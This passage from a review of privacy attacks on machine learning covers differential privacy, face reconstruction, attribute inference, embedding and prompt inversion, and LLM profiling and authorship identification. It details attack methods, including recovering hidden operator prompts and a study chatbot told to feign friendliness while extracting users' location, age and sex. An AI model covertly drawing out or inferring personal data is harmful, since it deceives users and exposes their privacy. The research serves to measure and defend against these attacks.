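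For the risk it does cover, the guarantee can be stronger than ε suggests. Kulynych and colleagues describe a training algorithm by a curve that gives, for each rate of false alarms, the smallest share of members that a membership test can miss. They applied this to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an ε of 10.6 and a second parameter, δ, that allows a tiny probability of a larger leak. Under a standard calculation from these two numbers, the release could raise an attacker's success rate by more than 99 percentage points. The curve lowers this worst case to 52 points. For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the maximum increase is below 0.001 points.

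These are mathematical limits, not results of attacks, and the last one depends on the baseline. If an attacker can already narrow down the disease from someone's age or medicines, his baseline is much higher than one in 10,000 and the tiny limit no longer applies. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer by choosing too low a baseline.

Their method also lets developers add about 20 per cent less noise for the same limit. In a test on a language model that classified text by sentiment, this raised accuracy from 52 to 70 per cent, with the attacker's worst-case gain held at 15 points. If Wu and colleagues' argument applies here, such improvements should also make it easier to infer attributes from patterns in the population.

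### Tests on neural networks

How attribute inference is measured affects what experiments on private training appear to show. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) used the member gap. They trained classifiers on images and on shopping records, with ε from 0.01 to 1,000. They attacked five randomly chosen attributes because neither dataset had an obviously sensitive one.

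Neural networks and many other models learn in a long series of steps, and private training usually adds noise at each one. With the simplest method of adding up the privacy loss across steps, a logistic regression on the images did no better than random guessing at an ε of 10, and the member gap was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. At an ε of 1,000, the model was almost as accurate as one trained without noise, and the gap was 9.3 points. Tighter accounting gave nearly full accuracy at an ε of 50, but the formal guarantee is almost empty even at that level. Jayaraman and Evans found that settings with useful accuracy gave essentially meaningless guarantees, although the attacks they tried revealed little.

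Three years later, in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, the same researchers asked how much the model adds to what an attacker already knows. They retrained their hospital and census networks with differential privacy at an ε of 1 and repeated the white-box attack that reads individual neurons. The table shows the attack's precision, without imputation, on the 100 people it ranked highest. Picking people at random would give a precision of 0.28 for the hospital data and 0.06 for the census data.

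| Data | Attacker's own records | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hospital | 50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Census | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Census | 50 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Training with differential privacy did not reduce the attacker's success by more than the variation between runs, and it may have increased the attacker's success on the census data. In the census model, the ten most informative neurons had an average correlation with Asian race of 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.38 after private training. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise used to obscure the effect of single records can accidentally strengthen some neurons' correlation with the sensitive attribute.

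The gap in precision between members and non-members was close to zero, as differential privacy guarantees when ε is small enough. When the attacker had 5,000 records of his own, his precision on the private hospital model was 0.49 for members and 0.48 for non-members. On the census model, it was 0.88 and 0.89. These models leak almost nothing by the measure Jayaraman and Evans used in 2019.

The hospital result also complicates the lesson from warfarin, because it shows that making a model less accurate does not necessarily hide an attribute. Private training cut the hospital network's accuracy on new patients from 46 to 30 per cent, yet the attacker could identify Hispanic patients as well as before. In the warfarin regression, the noise distorted the same coefficients that the attacker needed. The hospital network may have lost much of its ability to tell 100 surgical procedures apart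 while keeping broad patterns related to ethnicity. In the census network, private training reduced neither the accuracy on new people nor the attacker's success.

*SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026), a review of private training across several organisations, states that differential privacy protects against attribute inference in theory, because the guarantee assumes an attacker who knows more than a real one would. It also states that the guarantee doesn't directly reduce the risk, because differential privacy is meant to preserve information about the population. The two statements are consistent because differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a patient's own record but doesn't directly limit what he can learn from everyone else's. The review adds that an ε below 1 may help somewhat, as it did in the warfarin regression.

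Private training also leaves out the users of a finished model, for whom Jin and colleagues propose a different method, randomised smoothing.

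## Which other defences work, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record. Other defences change the model's outputs, the attributes it uses as inputs, or its training objective. Some remove the information any attacker would need to recover the attribute from the model's outputs. Others only hide the signals that a particular attack uses, so an attacker who finds different signals can get around them.

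### Rounding scores and rearranging a decision tree

Fredrikson and colleagues tested two simple defences in 2015 alongside their attacks on faces and survey answers. The black-box face attack depends on tiny changes in the model's confidence score. If a slightly brighter pixel raises the score from 0.4312 to 0.4313, the attacker knows to brighten it. One of the defences is to round the scores. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, both become 0.45, so the attacker can't tell that the brighter pixel raised the score.

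Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding the scores of the softmax model, which had given the sharpest reconstructions. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack produced no recognisable face, and with scores rounded to the nearest 0.1 it produced no image at all. They concluded that a service can avoid such attacks "with negligible degradation to utility", but they hadn't tested attackers who adapt to the rounding.

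Returning only a label is the most extreme form of rounding scores, yet a later attack by Kahla and colleagues reconstructs faces from labels alone. Rounding therefore blocks searches that rely on precise scores but leaves the information in the model. It also doesn't stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the exact scores.

The other defence controls where a decision tree tests the sensitive attribute. Fredrikson and colleagues changed the training algorithm so that it could use the infidelity answer only at a chosen level, from first to twelfth. For each level, they trained trees on 100 random samples of the steak survey and ran the white-box attack on them. The attack worked worst when the answer was tested near the top or bottom of the tree. Trees that tested it first predicted steak preference most accurately, and the attack on them was only 1 per cent more accurate than guessing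 "no" for everyone.

The trees tested the answer most often when it came eighth, and about a sixth as often when it came twelfth, because many branches had ended by then. If a person's branch never tests the answer, the tree contains no information about it for an attacker to find. The 1 per cent is less reassuring than it seems, because it amounts to about three people in each sample of about 300, and even the undefended attack had beaten the constant guess by only 3.5 points. The undefended attack was dangerous because of the dozen people it identified with certainty.

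### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

If a model doesn't use an attribute, an attacker can't recover it by trying each possible value. But the remaining attributes may be correlated with it. A dosing model trained without VKORC1 would probably recommend lower doses to Asian patients, who more often carry the A variant, so its recommendations would still give some information about which variant a patient has.

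*On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) measured how much such models reveal. The researchers trained neural networks on four datasets without giving them anyone's race or sex. The attacker sees only the network's score for a person. He also has records of other people from the same population, with their race and sex, and uses them to learn which scores are typical of each group. The table gives his *balanced accuracy*, the average of his success rates on the two groups. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

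| Data | What the model predicts | Race (%) | Sex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Income above $50,000 | 61 | 68 |
| Florida defendants | Reoffending | 62 | 57 |
| Medical survey | Heavy use of medical care | 60 | 62 |
| Photographs of faces | Age over 35 | 61 | 79 |

The last row shows a limit of this defence. A developer can't delete a person's sex from a photograph of their face the way they can delete a column from a table.

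These figures apply to an attacker who knows only the person's score. An attacker who knew all her other attributes could compute the score himself, so he would gain nothing from seeing it. With enough population data, he could infer her race or sex from those attributes at least as well as from the score.

Services that explain their predictions can reveal more than those that return predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Duddu and Boutet on explanations that report how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. Even when the sensitive attribute was removed from the training data and the input, correlated attributes could make the explanations differ between groups. Across four datasets and four kinds of model, the experiments inferred the sensitive attribute better from explanations than from predictions.

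Leaving an attribute out doesn't reduce accuracy if the model didn't need it. In warfarin dosing, leaving out VKORC1 would make the model much less accurate, because the gene has such a large effect on the dose. It would also prevent the 2014 attacker from using the model to learn what dose goes with each genotype.

### Making the output independent of the attribute

Developers can also train a model to give each output equally often in every group, a fairness rule called *demographic parity*. Write Ŷ for the model's label and S for the sensitive attribute. The rule requires, for every label y and every value s,

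Pr[Ŷ = y | S = s] = Pr[Ŷ = y]

An attacker who sees the label updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule:

Pr[S = s | Ŷ = y] = Pr[Ŷ = y | S = s] · Pr[S = s] / Pr[Ŷ = y] = Pr[S = s]

The two probabilities of the label cancel, so the attacker's belief about S does not change. No better attack can help, because the label by itself contains no information about S.

Real models satisfy the rule only approximately. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. An attacker who guesses "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone refused is right about 60 per cent of each group. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that if the approval rates of two groups differ by g, the best possible balanced accuracy from the label alone is

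1/2 · (1 + g)

Aalmoes and colleagues tested two training methods. *Exponentiated gradient descent* produces a set of classifiers that together satisfy the fairness rule, and picks one at random for each prediction. In *adversarial debiasing*, a second network is trained to infer the sensitive attribute from the model's scores, and the model is penalised when that network succeeds. Both methods brought the attacker's accuracy close to 50 per cent. Exponentiated gradient descent reduced the model's accuracy by 15 per cent on the census data and 5 per cent on the medical survey, and adversarial debiasing also reduced it significantly. Both methods may have another drawback. Chang and Shokri, cited by Aalmoes and colleagues, found that fairness training increases overfitting and makes membership inference easier, especially for minorities.

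However, in *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), the same researchers found that the protection varied widely and unpredictably with the share of each group in the data. The two results are compatible because the proof covers whatever gap remains after training, which may be large.

The choice of fairness rule also matters. *Equalised odds* requires error rates to be equal across groups, both among people whose true answer is "yes" and among those whose true answer is "no". A perfect classifier satisfies this rule because it makes no errors. If 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women earn more than $50,000, a perfect classifier labels 20 percentage points more men than women "yes", and the attacker's balanced accuracy is again 60 per cent. Aalmoes and colleagues confirmed that equalised odds did not stop their attack.

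Even perfect demographic parity can fail against an attacker with side information. Suppose a lender equalises its approval rates by approving men who earn more than $50,000 and women who earn more than $40,000. An attacker who sees only that an applicant was approved learns nothing about the applicant's sex. But one who also knows that the applicant earns $45,000 can infer that she is a woman. To prevent this, the lender's decisions would have to be independent of sex at each income level as well as across all applicants.

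Removing sex from the model's inputs would prevent this inference, but an attacker who knew only some of the inputs could still use the label to learn about the others, and through them about sex. Aalmoes and colleagues also mention an attack by Ferry and colleagues that uses knowledge of the fairness rule to improve guesses about the sensitive attribute. They consider it unrealistic because developers rarely reveal how they train their models, but a lender that wants to be recognised as fair might well announce its fairness rule.

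Demographic parity suits decisions that should not depend on the attribute. It would be dangerous in warfarin dosing, because the model would have to recommend the same range of doses to patients with the G/G and A/A genotypes, although their needs differ widely.

### Giving nearby inputs the same answer

*Robust Privacy*, which Jin and colleagues proposed in 2026, protects the person who submits a query. It uses *randomised smoothing*, a technique that other researchers had developed to protect classifiers from adversarial examples. The service answers each query in three steps:

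1. It makes many copies of the query and adds random, normally distributed noise to each.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It returns the label that most copies received.

A small change to the original query shifts the cloud of copies only slightly, so the most common label usually stays the same. An earlier theorem says how large a change the label is certain to survive. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A among noisy copies, every other label has a probability of at most p_B, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the label stays the same for every input within a distance of

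R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In an invented example, the noise added to a person's age has a standard deviation of 10 years, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then R is 5 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 13 years. If the person is 50 and the attacker knows everything else about her, he can't use the label to work out where her age falls between 37 and 63.

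The service can only estimate these probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee fails with a small probability α, which Jin and colleagues set at 1 per cent. An attacker trying to tell which of two nearby inputs produced a label can only guess when both give the same label, and he is then right half the time. The labels differ at most a fraction α of the time, so his overall probability of being right is at most (1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2.

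Jin and colleagues tested this on 100,000 health insurance records. The model labels people as high-risk or not, and the attacker wants to learn the age of someone labelled high-risk. He knows all her other attributes and queries the model to find the lowest age that would still receive that label. The compatible range runs from that age to 60. Without protection, the median width of this range was 23.50 years. The table shows the results for 5,000 noisy copies per query, with the noise measured in standard deviations of each attribute.

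| Noise (σ) | Median compatible range (years) | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.50 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 27.73 | 92.86 |
| 1.0 | 29.96 | 84.21 |

The largest amount of noise widened the range by about six and a half years and lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points. The range may have widened by more than this, because the attack ignores compatible ages above 60. Making more copies improves both privacy and accuracy, but each answer then takes thousands of runs of the model. With only 1,000 copies, the largest amount of noise gave a range of 28.37 years and an accuracy of 81.95 per cent.

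Within the guaranteed distance, Robust Privacy removes information from the answer instead of hiding it from one attack. An attacker can still use the population's age distribution to guess which age in the range is most likely. The guarantee also suits numbers better than yes-or-no secrets. It can hide whether someone is 50 or 55, but it hides a diagnosis only if R is greater than the distance between "yes" and "no" on the model's scale.

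### Smoothing against face reconstruction

Jin and colleagues also ran Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack on a model that recognises 1,000 celebrities. The attack relies on changes in the label near the current image, and smoothing makes these changes rarer. At the highest noise level, the attack's success rate fell from 73 to 4 per cent. The table compares milder settings with two other defences. In *randomised response*, the service sometimes returns a random wrong label.

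| Defence | Model accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73 |
| Randomised response | 95.4 | 71 |
| Differentially private training, least noise | 97.3 | 44 |
| Differentially private training, accuracy sacrificed | 61.7 | 17 |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.03 | 100 | 44 |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 98.4 | 21 |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.06 | 95.0 | 17 |

Smoothing clearly gives the best combination of accuracy and resistance to this attack. The comparison with differential privacy is weaker than it sounds, because ε ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, and the formal guarantee is meaningless at those values. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 photographs that the unprotected model had all identified correctly, so the loss of accuracy could be greater on harder photographs.

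The proof doesn't cover this attack. It limits how well someone can work out another person's query, whereas here the attacker writes every query himself. The experiment shows that smoothing blocks the search signal of one attack at its recommended settings. An attacker who probed farther from each image might recover some of that signal.

Smoothing also does not stop an attacker from copying the model. Jin and colleagues had an attacker send many queries to a smoothed image classifier and train a new model on the answers. The copy's accuracy rose and fell with the original's, so smoothing hindered copying mainly by making the original less accurate. An attacker can therefore still use many answers to learn how attributes are related across the population, even if each answer hides the details of one person.

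### Models that are certain about strangers

Most defences against white-box face reconstruction change how the developer trains the model, and researchers usually judge them by how far the attack's success rate falls. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues asked why it falls. They studied three defences:

- *BiDO* weakens the link between the photograph and the network's internal values.
- *MIDRE* blanks out random patches of the training photographs.
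- *Negative label smoothing* sets the training target slightly above 1 for the right person and slightly below 0 for everyone else.

All three defences raised the model's confidence on faces of people it was not trained on. For these faces, an undefended model had an average confidence of 0.42 in its best match, while the defended models averaged 0.60, 0.88 and 0.90. Among versions of the same defence at different strengths, those with the highest confidence on these faces were also the hardest to attack.

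A reconstruction attack adjusts a face to raise the model's confidence that it shows the victim. With an ordinary model, that confidence stays low until the face begins to resemble the victim. With a defended model, it can be almost total while the face still looks like someone else, so the search can't raise it any further and stops at the wrong face.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues divided the defended models' raw scores by a constant before converting them to confidence scores. This makes a model less confident but doesn't change its labels, so its accuracy stays the same. As they increased the constant from 4 to 35, the attack's success rate rose from 29 to 84 per cent, close to the 90 per cent for an ordinary model. The defended models therefore still contained most of the information about the faces. A white-box attacker can do the same division, so false certainty is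 a poor defence against an attacker who suspects it.

Negative label smoothing also makes a face recognition model worse at rejecting people who aren't enrolled, which systems usually do by setting a minimum confidence. With a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of enrolled people, the ordinary model wrongly accepted 19 per cent of strangers, and the model with negative label smoothing accepted 98 per cent. A watchlist that used the second model would raise an alarm for almost anybody.

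Zhang and colleagues recommend *Mixup* instead, a standard technique that trains the model on blends of two photographs and their labels. On FaceScrub, it cut the success rate of the PPA attack from 86 to 11 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. It also made the model less certain about strangers than an ordinary model is. Mixup gave the lowest attack success rate in seven of eight comparisons, but all eight used the attacks' original objective.

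### Attacks that adapt

A month earlier, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, had shown how much that objective matters. They made two simple changes to PPA, replacing the quantity it minimises and making its initial steps ten times as large. The table gives some of their results on FaceScrub. Distance is how far the reconstructions are from real photographs of the victim, as measured by a separate face recognition network. *Trap-MID* trains decoy patterns into the model to mislead the attack, and AT-AT is an experimental method discussed below.

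| Model | Success, standard attack (%) | Success, adapted attack (%) | Distance, standard | Distance, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 | 96.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| MIDRE | 45.6 | 70.4 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5 | 69.2 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Mixup | 48.8 | 90.6 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| AT-AT | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Negative label smoothing had seemed to stop nine attacks in ten, but the adapted attack succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. These success rates come from the kind of automatic test that Ho and colleagues showed to be unreliable, and Smith and colleagues also found large errors in it. When they replaced the test's classifier with one trained to resist adversarial examples, the standard attack's measured success rate against the undefended model fell from 82 to 46 per cent on the same images. The rate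 for one target model trained the same way rose from 43 to 90 per cent. The distances between the reconstructed and real faces are therefore useful supporting evidence. By that measure, the adapted attack came about as close to the real faces against negative label smoothing as the standard attack did against no defence.

Smith and colleagues' Mixup model was much easier to attack than Zhang and colleagues', even with standard PPA, so the two groups must have trained their models differently. Mixup may resist attacks better at Zhang and colleagues' settings, but the 11 per cent figure isn't reliable until someone has tried an adapted attack on a model trained that way.

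### Privacy at the price of robustness

AT-AT was the only method in the table that the adapted attack didn't weaken. It changes which patterns the model uses to recognise people. Some patterns, such as the shape of a nose, are visible to humans and survive small changes to the image. Others predict identity well but are invisible to humans, and tiny changes to the pixels can destroy them. A model that relies on invisible patterns can still identify the victim, but an attacker who inverts it doesn't get a recognisable face.

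According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, several published defences work by unintentionally shifting models towards invisible patterns. For three of them, a formula based on the models' resistance to adversarial examples explained 95 per cent of the variation in the attack's success. Smith and colleagues then tested whether this relationship held for newer defences and for ordinary training methods such as Mixup. The formula explained about 60 per cent of the variation with the standard attack and test, and 74 per cent with the adapted attack and the more robust classifier. Some apparent exceptions were models on which the standard attack had failed.

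AT-AT is designed to cause the shift and show its drawbacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on FaceScrub, an ordinary model still identified 85 per cent of photographs correctly after an adversary had made very small changes to the pixels, while the AT-AT model identified none. The defence does seem to have removed the visible likeness from the model, but anyone able to alter an image slightly could fool it. A model trained with Mixup still identified 76 per cent under the same test, and Zhang and colleagues present Mixup as a way to gain privacy with much less loss of robustness. Their comparison relies on the standard attack's low success rate, so the robustness lost for each gain in privacy would be greater if an adapted attack worked better. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off.

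### Compressed models

Developers often compress a network by storing its numbers at lower precision, for example with 4 bits each instead of 32. Rounding inside the network interferes with white-box attacks, because a small change to the image may leave every rounded value the same. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* confirms that one such attack got no usable gradient from 8-bit models. This doesn't show whether the information has gone, so the study concentrated on attacks that don't need the model's gradient. The table shows the results for a network that recognises the palm prints of 50 people.

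| Precision | Model accuracy (%) | Success using confidence scores (%) | Success using labels only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 99 | 54 | 20 |
| 8 bits | 98 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 bits | 98 | 28 | 18 |
| 4 bits | 60 | 32 | 20 |

Lower precision didn't reliably improve privacy. The label-only attack did better on the 8-bit model than on the original, and both attacks did slightly better at 4 bits than at 6, even though the 4-bit model was far less accurate. Each person accounts for 2 percentage points, so the small differences may be due to chance.

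The study also estimated how much information the model's predictions carry about the palm print. The estimate barely changed at 8 and 6 bits, yet the attack that used confidence scores succeeded only about half as often at 6 bits as at 32. Much of that protection probably came from making the search harder. At 4 bits, the predictions carried less information, but the model also lost much of its accuracy. On iris scans, 4-bit compression reduced the same attack's success rate from 91 to 34 per cent and the model's accuracy from 95 to 21 per cent.

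A more effective method gives more bits to the layers that matter most for recognition, then adjusts the rounding to recover accuracy without pushing the network's responses to different people further apart. For palm prints at an average of 4 bits, it reduced the attack's success rate from 54 to 26 per cent, while the model's accuracy fell only from 99.0 to 96.6 per cent.

### When the attacker can learn the correlation elsewhere

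All these defences change one model, which an attacker may not need. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that ordinary imputation is enough to guess some sensitive attributes. A defence can therefore stop the model from revealing anything extra and still leave the person exposed. For example, demographic parity can make a lender's decisions useless for inferring an applicant's sex, but an attacker could still guess it from the applicant's occupation.

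A clinic could drop VKORC1 from its own dosing model, smooth the model's answers or refuse all outside queries, but anyone who knew a patient's real dose could still use the consortium's published equation to guess the patient's VKORC1 genotype.

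## What changes with language models and with embeddings of text and DNA?

To infer a genotype from a warfarin dose, an attacker needs an equation for that one drug. A language model has learned correlations about almost everything people write about, and anyone can use it by typing a question. An attacker can paste in a stranger's forum posts and ask how old the writer is and where she lives. The attacker already has the input and uses the model to interpret it. People often confuse this with model inversion, in which an attacker works back from an output to an input.

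Attackers can now sometimes use model inversion to recover an entire input, because some newer models produce outputs that contain far more information than a dose or a label.

### Recovering text from an embedding

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent an input. Text embeddings usually have several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software uses this to find the stored documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Some companies send only the embeddings to an outside database service, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

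Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption fails for short texts. Their attacker has someone's embedding and can query the model that made it. Their method, Vec2Text, has five steps:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a language model, the inverter, to produce each text from its embedding.
2. He runs the inverter on the victim's embedding to get a first guess.
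3. He embeds the guess and compares the result with the victim's embedding.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, takes the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a new guess.
5. He repeats steps 3 and 4, keeping the guesses whose embeddings are closest to the victim's.

Unlike the warfarin attacker, an attacker who reconstructs a text from its embedding can check his answer by embedding it and comparing the two embeddings. Two texts rarely share an embedding, so an exact match almost certainly means that he has the original.

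Morris and colleagues measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50 rounds of correction and several guesses in parallel, they recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages word for word from one open model, and 61 per cent from a model sold by OpenAI. For passages averaging 81 tokens, the rate for the OpenAI model fell to 8 per cent. With hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, they recovered 26 per cent exactly and 89 per cent of the full names. The names were fake ones inserted into anonymised notes, so they must have come from the embeddings and not from knowledge of the patients.

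In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and confirmed that the attack works less well on longer texts. They also recovered some passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested Vec2Text on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack exactly recovered 47 per cent of health prompts and 25 per cent of general prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For a Mistral model, the figures were 32 and 19 per cent. The tests allowed only five rounds of correction and no parallel guesses, so an attacker who used more of either would probably do better. The paper did not measure how many prompts could be guessed without the embedding. Few people could guess a whole sentence word for word, but stock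 phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health prompts easier. The paper also did not count how often an imperfect reconstruction still named the right disease.

Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one that uses a small number of leaked embeddings and another that needs no training, though both must query the victim's embedding model. Every reconstruction attack it reviews requires either access to that model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings.

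Adding noise to the embeddings seems to hinder inversion with little loss of search quality. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that reduced search quality by only 2 per cent but cut the reconstructions' word-overlap score to 13 per cent of its former value. Seputis and colleagues found that storing each number in the embedding with only 8 bits also hindered the attack and preserved search quality. But both groups used ready-made inverters trained on unaltered embeddings, so their tests don't show how well an attacker could do by training a new inverter on noisy or rounded ones.

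### Recovering DNA from an embedding

*Genomic foundation models* learn general patterns from large collections of DNA and can turn any stretch of it into an embedding. A hospital might share such embeddings with a partner to avoid sharing the sequences themselves. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tested what someone who intercepted the embeddings could recover.

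The three models attacked were Evo 2, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) and DNABERT-2. Each model produces a list of numbers for every piece of a sequence, and users commonly average these lists into one. Averaging discards the explicit order of the pieces, but each piece's numbers also reflect its neighbours, so some information about order survives.

The attacker cuts the public human reference genome into stretches of 10 to 100 letters, embeds them, and trains a decoder to predict each stretch's length and letters from its embedding. Kreuer and colleagues trained on roughly one to four million stretches of each length and tested on another 50,000. They scored each reconstruction by how few single-letter changes would turn it into the true sequence, with 100 per cent for a perfect copy. Random letters scored 34 to 44 per cent.

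| Model | Similarity, 10 letters (%) | Similarity, 100 letters (%) | Sites needed, positions known | Sites needed, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 67 | 67 | 32 | 64 |
| NTv2 | 98 | 68 | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 56 | 51 | 256 | never reached |

Evo 2 was unusually hard to invert at 10 letters, but its reconstructions were almost perfect at 15 and 20.

Random letters are a weak baseline. Two people's DNA is the same at about 999 positions in every 1,000, so an attacker who knows where a stretch comes from could copy it from the reference genome and score close to 100 per cent without the embedding. Only the few letters that vary between people are private, and Kreuer and colleagues didn't measure how often the decoder got those right.

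They did test whether the reconstructions could identify someone, which depends on those letters. The attacker has the DNA of 1,000 people and knows that the target is one of them. He decodes the target's embeddings at several sites, each 25 letters long, compares the results with every candidate's DNA, and picks the best overall match. The last two columns of the table give the smallest tested number of sites at which he was right 99 per cent of the time, using only sites that contained a common genetic variant. With randomly chosen sites and known positions, he needed 512 for Evo 2 and NTv2, and 4,096 for DNABERT-2.

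This attacker already has the target's DNA, and so her genotype. The attack lets him learn which embeddings are hers, along with anything else the shared dataset records about her, such as a diagnosis.

The warfarin attacker had a single number, which many combinations of genes, diet and illness could produce, so he got a probability for each genotype. An embedding has no such noise, because the same sequence always gives essentially the same numbers. It also has ample capacity to encode the sequence, since 100 letters of DNA carry at most 200 bits and an NTv2 embedding has 1,024 numbers. The target's DNA doesn't have to be in anyone's training data, so differentially private training doesn't protect her, just as it doesn't protect the user of the insulin service.

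### Recovering a prompt from a reply

A language model's reply can also reveal the *prompt*, the text given to the model. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes two possible attackers. One controls a computer in a chain of computers that run the model together, and sees a single reply to another person's prompt. The other is a customer of an online service who collects many replies to work out the operator's hidden instructions.

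An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker sees. Before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used these probabilities from several successive steps to recover hidden prompts word for word, and succeeded 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods. In one test the rate rose from 17 to 60 per cent.

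Most users see only the text a language model generates. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, had a target model generate text, reversed the order of its tokens, and trained a second model to continue the reversed text. Given a reversed reply, this second model writes the prompt backward. After further training on 400 real prompts, it had an exact-match score of 65 per cent on 100 others. The target was a very small Qwen model. For the larger Llama 2, the score was 17 per cent.

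Suhail and colleagues define an exact match as a prompt recovered in full. But their score for overlapping tokens was slightly below 65 per cent, which couldn't happen if 65 per cent of the prompts were perfect, so the 65 per cent figure more likely counts matching tokens. A year earlier, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) had concluded in *GPT, But Backwards* that no method could reliably recover an input from the output text alone. Their own method recovers natural text of up to 17 tokens, but it needs white-box access and the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

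### Guessing attributes from what people write

An attacker can profile someone with a language model without inverting anything. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attack as giving a ready-made model the person's text, with instructions before and after it.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a writer who complains about traffic at a roundabout near the Industrial Area, mentions a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. She doesn't state her city or age, but Doha has a well-known district called the Industrial Area, and someone who was at school in 2010 is now probably about 28 to 33.

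Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, made the first large test of such guesses. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled the users' attributes by hand. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from the comments. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was right 85.5 per cent of the time with its first guess. Its accuracy was 98 per cent for sex, 86 per cent for location, 78 per cent for age and 63 per cent for income. Health was not among the eight attributes tested.

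The researchers inferred the "right" answers themselves, and the users had not confirmed them. The test therefore measured how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, and couldn't have shown it to be more accurate than they were. The readers also had help that the model lacked, including web searches and the names of the forums where the comments appeared. Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored only the labels they were fairly sure of, about two of the eight per user. The 85.5 per cent is therefore not the share of attributes that a model could infer about an ordinary Reddit user.

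*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) has a firmer baseline, though it infers attributes from the advertisements people saw, not from their writing. Google's Gemini chose the right age band for 41 per cent of users, while always choosing the most common band in the Australian census would have been right for 21 per cent. On average, Gemini missed by less than one band, and the census guess by about two. Language models clearly beat human guessers on employment and education, but models and humans both did poorly on income.

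Chatbots can also draw out the clues they need to infer personal attributes. Staab and colleagues instructed a chatbot to seem friendly while steering the conversation towards the user's home location, age and sex. They tested it on simulated users, played by language models that were instructed not to reveal these facts. The chatbot inferred location correctly 60 per cent of the time, age 50 per cent and sex 68 per cent. The result for sex is not far above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, and real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

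### Recognising the writer

A language model may recognise who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, with no web access or list of candidates. It named the writers of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. It also identified the usernames behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments.

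The training data matters a great deal here. The model identified who wrote 69 per cent of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by users with none. Desai and colleagues also asked it to rate its familiarity with each username. It named the right user in all five runs for 93 per cent of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4 per cent of those by users it rated unfamiliar.

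The comments were too recent to be in the training data, so the model must have recognised these users from their other writing. Differential privacy for single posts would give them little protection, since an ε of 0.1 for one post becomes an ε of 50 for 500 posts.

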